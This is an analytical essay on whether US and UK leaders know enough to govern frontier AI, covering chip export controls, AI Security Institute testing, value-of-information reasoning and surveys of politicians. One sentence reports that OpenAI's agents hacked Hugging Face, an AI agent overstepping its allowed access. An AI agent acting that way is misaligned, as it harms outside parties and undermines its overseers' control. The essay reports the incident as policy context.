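# Are political leaders in the US and UK well enough informed to govern frontier AI competition?

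## What leaders decide about frontier AI, and what "sufficiently informed" means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems, and a single system may write software, answer chemistry questions and look for weaknesses in a computer network. Presidents, prime ministers and legislators now decide which countries may buy the chips these systems run on, and whether a government laboratory tests a new system before its public release. In both decisions, they must consider how to treat China as a competitor. Critics often complain that politicians do not know enough to make these decisions. Some mean that ministers could not explain how the technology works, others that governments lack the facts, and others simply that they dislike what the politicians decided.

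Companies make AI systems, or models, by training them, which means running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training a model and then using it to answer users both take a great deal of computing power, which comes from specialised chips. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and consists of billions of components that store, move and process data. The best-known designer of AI chips is the American company Nvidia. Developers can rent computing power instead of owning chips, and some Chinese firms rent it from overseas data centres full of Nvidia hardware, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

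An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods or technology to certain foreign buyers, or requires a government licence for it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the American chip controls work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, can put a company such as Huawei on its Entity List, after which exporters need a licence to supply it with listed goods. It can also control a class of chips or chipmaking machines for an entire country. Since 2020 the rules have also covered any firm, including foreign ones, that uses American equipment to make chips for Huawei. BIS may approve sales case by case, so a licence requirement is not necessarily a ban, and much of the political argument is about how officials use that discretion.

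A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, in which testers might set it a hacking exercise of known difficulty and record how often it succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, published two years of such results in December 2025. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, and the length of some cyber tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that pace, results are soon out of date. They also don't settle what leaders should do, and the department presented them as data for decision-makers, without policy recommendations.

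### Who decides in Washington

The President holds most of the US government's power over chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives him standing authority to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, even when no emergency has been declared (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls and chairs a process that includes the Defense Department and others. The Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without Congress's approval.

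The department that issues a rule may not have made the decision behind it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against remote access, the renting of restricted chips through data centres in third countries. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interpreted that wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. White House involvement predates this rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) observed, with approval, that the Trump and Biden administrations had both begun exerting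 more control over BIS. Before judging whether Commerce understood a chip rule, we therefore need to know whether Commerce officials chose it.

Until this year the controls covered only chips and the tools that make them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known American use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign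 access*. The executive branch can now cut off users' access to a commercial model within days on the basis of a technical judgement.

Congress can reduce the President's discretion by passing tightly worded statutes, and three bills would remove some of it. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation, for at least 18 months; the Chip Security Act would require a mechanism for tracking exported chips; and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act but did not endorse the bills, according to The Korea Times'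 *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Congress can also require the executive to give it information. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that BIS had published none of its customary annual reports on trade with China since 2022, and suggested that legislators might require quarterly reports on licensing decisions. This power matters more in Washington than it would in London, because members of Congress draft so much of the legislation themselves. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that civil servants play a larger part in developing policy in a parliamentary system.

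### Who decides in London

In Britain the Prime Minister and his ministers set policy, and Parliament passes the laws and questions the government. Andy Burnham, Prime Minister since July 2026, gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. At the end of November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the latest Budget put another £500 million into a package that covers frontier AI testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Parliament has had less to decide. Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but more than a year later the government had introduced no such bill, according to *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an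 opinion piece on the party-aligned site LabourList.

The two countries face different decisions because the United States is home to the leading developers and controls the chips, while Britain mostly tests and uses systems that others build. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. When ministers set up AISI in November 2023, the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tests of new frontier models both before and after release, but testing before release requires developers to hand over their models.

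That dependence showed in September 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier that month, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, though Anthropic had reportedly held back its own latest model. While the request stood, what the British Prime Minister could learn from his own testers depended partly on a decision in Washington. The US had dropped the request by 11 October, if the Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) is right.

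The consequences of an error also differ. An American President who misjudges how badly China needs Nvidia's chips changes what China can buy, while the same mistake by a British Prime Minister has little effect. The Prime Minister instead needs to know how exposed British public services are to AI-assisted attacks, how far he can rely on American companies for access, and what other governments might agree to when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

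### Who has to know what

Whether leaders are informed involves three separate questions: what a leader personally understands, what the government's institutions know, and whether that knowledge reaches the decision-maker in time. A government can do well on one and badly on another.

Leaders delegate technical questions, and the case for doing so is as strong in AI as in medicine or monetary policy. But they still have to choose whom to believe, so they need some knowledge of their own. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a revenue strategy that colours their views on chip sales. A politician who cannot see that conflict of interest will mistake a sales argument for a technical one. The article sets a sensible minimum for legislators and their staff, which is enough technical literacy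 to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. Some offices seem to fall well short of that. Hammond describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) is the classic statement of the institutional problem. Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments have regular inflation figures to help them manage the economy but nothing comparable for AI, and that officials' practice of convening experts when a problem comes up is too slow and haphazard. They propose that governments measure AI capabilities and impacts repeatedly, so that changes stand out, and do much of this work in-house. They recommend this partly because the work trains public servants who can then advise other departments, and partly because a government that buys all its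 knowledge depends on the seller. Without this capacity, they predicted, governments would fall further behind companies in their knowledge of AI, and surprised policymakers would turn to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

Clark worked at Anthropic when he wrote this, and his proposal would have required little of companies. Governments would test products that any customer could buy, without seeking privileged access to internal work. Five years later, that looks too modest. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that officials need to learn of dangerous models before release, and calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers. It also concedes that existing benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter, so even full access would leave gaps in what officials know.

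An institution's knowledge doesn't help a leader who never hears it or hears it too late. In November 2026, the British government passed such knowledge on fairly well. AISI briefed the Prime Minister by letter, and he read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee, including the uncertainty. AISI's experts "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). With chip controls, the problem is delay. The Congressional Research Service observes that BIS takes time to develop a rule, and that the process may alert companies that a rule is coming, so that Chinese buyers can stockpile. Officials may have understood the technology well and still acted after the chips had shipped.

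### How much information is enough

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better a decision is expected to turn out if its maker learns something before choosing. By this standard, a leader is sufficiently informed when nothing the leader could still learn in time would improve the expected result enough to justify the resources and delay involved. This is stricter than Whittlestone and Clark's definition of measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, because some uncertainty makes no difference to what a leader should do.

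In a hypothetical case, a leader must decide whether to allow or block chip sales to a rival country. The leader thinks the rival is equally likely to be nearly self-sufficient in chips or still dependent on imports. If the rival is nearly self-sufficient, sales bring in money and help it little, while a ban only loses business. If the rival is dependent, sales supply chips it cannot get elsewhere. All numbers in this example are invented.

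| | Rival nearly self-sufficient | Rival still dependent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow sales | +4 | −6 | −1 |
| Block sales | −1 | +3 | +1 |

Without more information, the leader should block, for an expected value of 1. Now suppose a perfectly reliable report will arrive before the decision, and is equally likely to show that the rival is self-sufficient or dependent. The leader will allow sales and get 4 if the rival is self-sufficient, or block and get 3 if it is dependent. The average is 3.5, so the report is worth the extra 2.5. The real counterpart would be a report on whether Chinese firms can make chips of consistent quality in the quantities China needs, which the Congressional Research Service suggested Congress might demand from BIS.

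Real reports are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever kind of rival the leader faces, following it yields 2.1 on average, and its value falls to 1.1. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing, because the leader will block sales regardless of its findings. Allowing sales is the better choice only if the leader is more than about 64 per cent sure that the rival is self-sufficient, and a report with 60 per cent accuracy can never make the leader that sure. A perfect report is also worth nothing if it arrives after the chips have shipped.

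A leader with different aims could face the same facts but value the revenue from sales, or the goodwill they bring in a trade negotiation, enough to add 10 to the payoff of allowing them in both cases. Allowing would then yield 14 or 4, against −1 or 3 for blocking. Because allowing is better in both cases, even the perfect report would be worth nothing to this leader. Revenue has figured in actual decisions. In August 2025, BIS approved sales of two chips to China on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

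A critic who uses the first set of payoffs will conclude that the revenue-minded leader made a mistake, because the choice has an expected value of −1, compared with 1 for blocking sales. If the rival turns out to be dependent, the choice will look like ignorance. But the leader may have read every briefing, and better briefings would not have changed the choice. The quality of a decision therefore does not by itself show how well informed the leader was. Even a leader who blocks sales without reading anything will be right half the time. To show that a leader was ignorant, a critic has to identify something that the leader did not know, could have learned in time, and would have acted on.

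The last condition is the hardest to establish. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, disclosed that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. When asked about it, Trump described a disagreement over aims. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, he said that one side wanted "to be friendly with China" and the other "to have a blowup with China", and that he found both views acceptable. If he described the dispute correctly, more information about Megaspeed would probably not have settled it. But officials who favour good relations with Beijing may also ask for stronger proof before they act, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish that from not wanting to know.

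## Four answers to the question, and the arguments for them

Observers of the two governments give four main answers. Some say leaders know too little about AI. Others say leaders know a fair amount but learned it from companies that sell AI. Still others think governments know enough but fail to act on what they know. And some think nobody can know enough, because experts disagree about how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is. One person can hold several of these views. Kevin Kosar, for example, believes both that Congress lacks expertise and that it does not want to pay for any.

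### Leaders know too little

Kosar calls American legislators amateurs, without intending an insult, because voters in a representative democracy send people from different backgrounds to write laws, and few of them work at the forefront of science. They can manage if they have time to learn a subject or staff who already know it, but with AI they often have neither. Transformer counts 1,346 AI bills that legislators in 48 states introduced in 2026, and describes a draft federal framework for frontier models that runs to almost 270 pages. Samuel Hammond says technical talent is scarce in Congress, "especially on the right", and AI companies offer salaries that Congress cannot match. Congress also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and in 2018 Kosar and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, proposed that Congress rebuild a version of it.

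The most detailed British account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García Martínez, a campaigner at ControlAI. The group wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She describes her meetings with members of the Westminster and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff.

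Some of these gaps could change a vote. One parliamentarian assured García Martínez that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. Anyone who believes that has little reason to want a law. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez also quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver met with staff from at least five congressional offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, who were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Staff would not draft a bill to create a protection they thought already existed.

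These accounts could overstate or understate how much politicians know. García Martínez at first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, who probably knew more than their colleagues. But she judged their knowledge by impression, and an organisation that briefs politicians has a reason to conclude that they need briefing.

A critic can accept all of this and still say it hardly matters, because leaders delegate technical questions, and the backbenchers, peers and devolved legislators whom García Martínez met do not choose which models AISI tests. Kosar answers that delegation requires a disinterested broker who can tell legislators what the other people in the room have left out. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that after a shocking AI incident, when Congress would be most willing to act, the typical legislator in the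 debate will know much less than the typical participant does now.

If politicians' main problem is lack of knowledge, their mistakes should be basic and should not consistently favour any side, and a good briefing should change what they do. ControlAI has some evidence on briefings. Its campaign statement cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported it. More than 100 parliamentarians supported it by February 2026, and more than 125 by July, according to Fortune (2026). Eleven MPs from three parties, including two of the campaign's signatories, also co-sponsored an amendment that would require the Secretary of State to report on what might cause an AI emergency, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

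Signatures are a poor measure of understanding, though. García Martínez says support grew faster after the first 40 or 50 names, when supporters began introducing colleagues and more constituents wrote in. Some later signatories may have learned a good deal about AI, but others may have signed because they trusted a friend. A better test would compare the MPs she briefed with similar MPs who had no briefing.

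### Leaders learn from people with a stake in the answer

On this view, politicians hear plenty about AI, but the people who know most about it work for the companies that any rule would bind, so politicians depend on what those companies choose to tell them. Developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Wiblin thinks Congress should make company staff say under oath which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training now, how much computing power they use, and whether any of them ran a safety test with results too embarrassing to publish.

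Industry briefings can distort a decision even when every claim in them is true, because companies choose which facts to present. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical staff. Several of the people García Martínez met, especially MPs and their staff, said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. Briefings about China can be selective too, whether they come from Nvidia or other companies. A developer who tells ministers that Chinese rivals are close behind may be right, but is also giving them a reason to be lenient with developers at home.

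Critics of corporate influence could point to September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies suddenly seemed to agree on regulation. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that House Speaker Mike Johnson played down his own role and spoke of a "partnership" with the companies. In the Senate, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks on a bill. Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry regulate itself.

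Other critics distrust the warnings about AI more than the reassurances. Parliamentarians sometimes tell García Martínez that technology executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investment, since a product that seems dangerously powerful also seems valuable. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's best-known scientists, give the same warnings, that Hinton left Google to do so, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. That's a good answer to the charge of salesmanship, but the people giving these warnings could be sincere and still be wrong.

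Her own method shows how much experts' names can help persuade politicians. When she tells a parliamentarian that AI could cause extinction, she expects to hear "How so?" When she instead shows the list of people who signed a 2023 warning, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the parliamentarian scans the names and takes the claim seriously. She then explains the reasons. But a politician convinced by the names alone has learned who is worried without learning why, and some of those people run the companies in question.

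Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did, with people and organisations in control of it, and they do not accuse anyone of faking danger. They argue that research on AI risk concentrates on what models could do and neglects what people do with them. They say very little is known about how criminals and hostile states actually use AI. The best-known database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so its contents depend on what journalists choose to cover. They want governments to fund research on how people use AI and to require reporting that would support it.

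They also warn that acting on the alarm could strengthen the largest companies. Licences for building models, bans on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and export controls on hardware all restrict who can have powerful AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such policies to reduce competition. A large developer might therefore lose less from an alarmed government than first appears, although this doesn't show that any developer raises the alarm for that reason.

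The companies' disagreements with each other weaken this argument. Anthropic was among the sceptics of the Senate talks that OpenAI supported. Wiblin says that AI companies are "begging" for time to test their systems, while Trump opposes any binding regulation, so he can't simply be repeating what developers tell him. Defenders of the argument can reply that rivals correct each other only where their interests differ. OpenAI might point out a flaw in Anthropic's model, but neither company gains from a rule that all test results must be public.

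If the problem is corporate influence rather than plain ignorance, officials' mistakes should tend to favour whoever briefed them. Their statements should also stay close to the companies' claims where only the companies have data, and depart from them where a government laboratory such as AISI has run its own tests.

### Governments know enough and do not act

Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan in early 2025, soon after Buchanan left the Biden White House, where he was a senior adviser on AI. According to Timothy Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thought that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade, so it would be hard to claim that nobody near the President had considered the possibility. But his example doesn't clearly support the view that governments know enough, because he was trying to persuade policymakers, among others, to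 take the prospect more seriously, which suggests he thought many of them did not take it seriously enough.

British ministers have spoken explicitly about the danger of advanced AI. García Martínez quotes Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, who told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The head of MI5, the domestic security service, has warned of autonomous systems that might evade human control, and the House of Lords Library briefed peers on a question that put this warning to the government. Members of the Lords repeatedly questioned ministers about superintelligence in January 2026. A lack of warnings therefore does not explain the delay to the bill that Labour had promised.

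People who hold this view disagree about what is missing. Kosar blames incentives. Congress can make its research agencies as large as it likes, and they cost a tiny share of federal spending. But voters tend to think Congress has too many staff already, so few politicians will argue for more, even if they know what expertise they lack.

Wiblin's account is mostly about votes. The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, and he thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get those votes at the present level of concern, and telling the bill's supporters more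 about AI would not add any.

Lee asks what policymakers should do if they take seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. An official may be sure that such a system is coming and still have no idea whether to license its developers, subsidise them or leave them alone. García Martínez met the same difficulty when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" If this is what holds governments back, they lack knowledge after all, because they know about the danger but not how to address it.

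That can't be the whole explanation, because some remedies are useful whichever view of AI is correct. Wiblin thinks a disaster caused by superintelligent machines is more likely than not unless the race slows. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of disaster as speculative. Yet all three favour whistleblower protections, incident reporting and more technical capacity inside government, and Wiblin sees signs that the first two might win supermajorities in Congress. Congress has still not passed these modest measures, and uncertainty about the future is a weak excuse when people with such different expectations support them. Ignorance was a better excuse in December 2024, when those five offices thought the whistleblower laws already applied, but it has become less convincing with each year of hearings and briefings.

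To confirm this answer, a historian would look for written records in which officials described a problem accurately before making the decision that critics call ignorant. The historian would also look for a case where the same people changed course when the politics changed, although they had learned nothing new. Accidents are bad test cases because they inform politicians and frighten voters at the same time. Wiblin says two events did the most to build support in Congress: the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. Both events brought new information and new pressure, so the rise in support fits the first answer as well as the third.

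### Nobody can know enough

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with advice from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers in its executive summary. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may come first.

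Consulting more experts does not resolve the politician's dilemma. At one gathering on Capitol Hill, according to Rep. Dave Min's office, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told lawmakers that he did not think AI would kill us. He still wanted the government to fund safety research, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its lead in AI if Congress ignored national security. A lawmaker who listened to everyone would still have had to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the disagreement between the two camps to differences in worldview and in what each accepts as evidence. They doubt that experiments will settle those differences, so they expect the disagreement to continue.

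Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the method used in the previous section's chip-sales example, which is to weight each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. They say that a probability must be based on either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. An AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

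Such differences matter a great deal for expensive policies. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a licensing system for developers would cost 20 and certainly prevent it. Licensing is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, so a forecaster who puts it at 10 per cent should support licensing and one who puts it at 0.2 per cent should not. A rule that makes companies report dangerous incidents would cost 0.1 units and prevent the catastrophe one time in ten. This is worthwhile above 0.1 per cent, so both forecasters should support it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this robustness, and would add that incident reports are useful even if no catastrophe is coming.

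Some people who accept that nobody knows enough conclude that governments should make rules they can easily change. Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argue for this in *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, published in Notice & Comment. They start from two obstacles to good planning that the economist Friedrich Hayek saw. First, useful knowledge is scattered among many people, a problem regulators can reduce by inviting comments before they make a rule. Second, some of the knowledge does not exist yet, because nobody can know in advance how companies will respond to a rule or what they will invent. Kiesling and Lee conclude that regulators should still act, but through pilot schemes, scheduled reviews and sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it.

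Others read Hayek as a reason for governments to do less. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, Jeffrey Depp argues that the American debate over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI misses the point, because neither knows enough to do it well. According to a summary by the Committee for Justice, which published his earlier essay on the same theme, he thinks better data would not help because uncertainty is part of innovation itself. In Britain, the Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* argues that if developers do not know what people will want AI for, officials certainly don't, so the state should keep to general laws, such as those against killing, poisoning and libel, and leave people's uses for AI to be discovered through the market.

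Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has made the best-known case for this approach. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argued that policymakers should not try to prevent every hypothetical disaster. He calls his alternative "permissionless innovation". According to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks that people should be free to experiment with a technology unless it poses a concrete near-term threat, and that narrow laws can deal with particular abuses.

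Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think that rash laws do more harm than late ones because laws are so hard to repeal. Companies reorganise around a statute, and the people who make a living from compliance then defend it. Their AI example is a set of bills in California and New York that applied some of their stricter duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Legislators meant to catch a few giant models, but ordinary models soon reach such thresholds too. Dickinson and Frazier would rather have courts apply the existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation, and have legislatures add temporary statutes where that leaves a gap.

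The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that legislators can act now and revise the rule when they know more. Dickinson and Frazier accept that sunset clauses would help, but doubt that legislators will patiently review their own laws, since voters reward visible action. Yet their case for waiting assumes that society can recover from whatever happens in the meantime. That is plausible when a chatbot defames someone, because the victim can sue and the company can fix the product, but a court cannot undo a pandemic that somebody engineered with a model's help.

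Hayek's argument also seems stronger for some questions than for others. It is a good reason to doubt that officials can say what AI should be used for. But AISI can find out, without any theory of the future economy, whether a particular model can break into a computer network. Officials' ignorance is also not automatically a reason for inaction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* notes that regulators who cannot predict a rule's effects fall back on rules of thumb, which often lead them to regulate too little as well as too much.

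If the disagreement is irreducible, experts who see the same new evidence should disagree about as much as before, and agencies with large technical staffs should forecast AI progress no better than agencies without them. The two policy conclusions need a different test, which is whether legislators revised laws passed early in a technology's development as they learned more, or left them in force after the technology had changed.

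### Where the four answers part

What a reformer should do depends on which of these answers is right. Congress could hire several hundred technical staff, which would help a great deal if the problem is ignorance but very little if it is a veto. It could also force companies to hand over their test results, which would correct a one-sided picture but would not resolve disagreement among experts who interpret the same results differently.

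| Disputed point | Leaders know too little | Leaders learn from interested parties | Governments know but do not act | Nobody can know enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do leaders understand? | Little beyond everyday use | A fair amount, with a slant | Enough to decide | No more than the divided experts do |
| Do institutions reach them? | Seldom, for lack of independent staff | Companies usually get there first | Yes, the warnings arrive | Yes, but with conflicting advice |
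| Is the evidence good enough? | Yes, but leaders have not absorbed it | The best of it stays inside companies | Yes, at least for modest measures | No, and waiting may not fix it |
| Did bad decisions come from ignorance? | Mostly | From one-sided knowledge | No, from incentives, votes or aims | From uncertainty that everyone shared |
| Would better information change decisions? | Yes | Yes, if it is independent | Rarely | Only in part |

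Surveys and public statements can partly show what politicians understand, and the record of advisers and testing bodies can show what information reached them. It is harder to establish whether ignorance caused a particular bad decision, because that requires knowing what officials believed when they made it. American chip controls are an unusually useful case because officials have revised the rules several times since 2022 and have explained publicly what they thought each version would do.

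## What surveys and public statements show about politicians' knowledge

No published survey appears to have tested what British MPs or members of Congress know about AI. Pollsters and journalists have asked politicians how well informed they feel, how often they use chatbots and which policies they favour, and others have collected politicians' public statements. A politician could look good on all of these measures without knowing that requiring a licence for chip exports is different from banning them.

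### How much politicians think they know

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the polling company YouGov questioned 108 MPs online for Appraise, a network of people who work on AI policy. According to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Carter reported in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 6 per cent of the MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to govern AI.

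With so few respondents, the true share of MPs who felt they understood AI's implications for society could have been anywhere between 16 and 30 per cent. Britain has also had a general election since the survey, and nobody seems to have published an answer to the same question from the new Parliament. Specialists still argue about the implications YouGov asked about, so an MP who admitted to not understanding them may have been giving a reasonable answer.

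Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem* reports how several members of Congress rated their understanding of AI from one to ten in 2023. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5 and Representative Nancy Mace "eight or nine". Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Don Bacon, who had read a couple of books on AI, both gave themselves about a five.

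Lieu and Bacon probably did not know the same amount about AI. Fox News did not define the scale, so Lieu may have compared himself with AI researchers and Bacon with other politicians. People who have studied a subject can see more of the gaps in their knowledge, and Lieu added, "There's a lot I don't know." Politicians also have reasons to overstate or understate what they know. A legislator sponsoring an AI bill will want to sound informed, while one who wants Congress to go slowly loses nothing by claiming to know little. Self-ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much politicians know.

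*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger American survey of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The survey asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position. About 52 per cent said they would not, and 30 per cent said they would. This was a better question because tying it to the respondent's own job gives everyone roughly the same standard. But these officials have no say over chip exports or model testing, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to face any AI decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to prepare.

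Officials who felt uninformed about AI still had opinions on it. Support among officials for government regulation of AI rose from 56 per cent in 2022 to 74 per cent in 2023, so some must have wanted regulation while doubting their own ability to make decisions about AI. People often want rules for things they don't understand, so researchers cannot infer a politician's knowledge from the politician's position.

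### What they use, want and expect

Most of the surveys from 2025 and 2026 do not measure how well politicians understand AI. The largest, by the consultancy Penta Group, covered 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and government agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported the results in April 2026. Six in ten respondents used AI at least once a day. The share who said AI informed their perspective on a topic rose from 17 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent, about the same as the shares who cited experts or web searches.

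Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom the pollster asks. Agility PR Solutions (2026) reported that 96 per cent of Washington "policy insiders" on a panel run by Quadrant Strategies used AI daily. Penta's figure comes from people in government, who may use AI less than lobbyists and consultants do.

A staffer who has used a chatbot daily for a year has probably caught it inventing facts and noticed when a new version improved. But drafting newsletters with a model does not show whether it can break into a computer network, which a minister needs to know before deciding how to test it. Some staff do not read the output. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time-stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill, and Luna responded, "Most staff use it."

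Opinion surveys measure knowledge even less directly. In the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), 57 per cent of congressional aides wanted a mixture of federal and state AI rules. Two aides who understand the technology equally well could disagree about this because they hold different views on states' rights. Outsiders' opinions of politicians don't measure politicians' knowledge directly either. Hale, in *The next few months and years will be pivotal*, reported that many British technology workers doubt politicians' understanding of AI, but the workers had not tested any politicians' knowledge.

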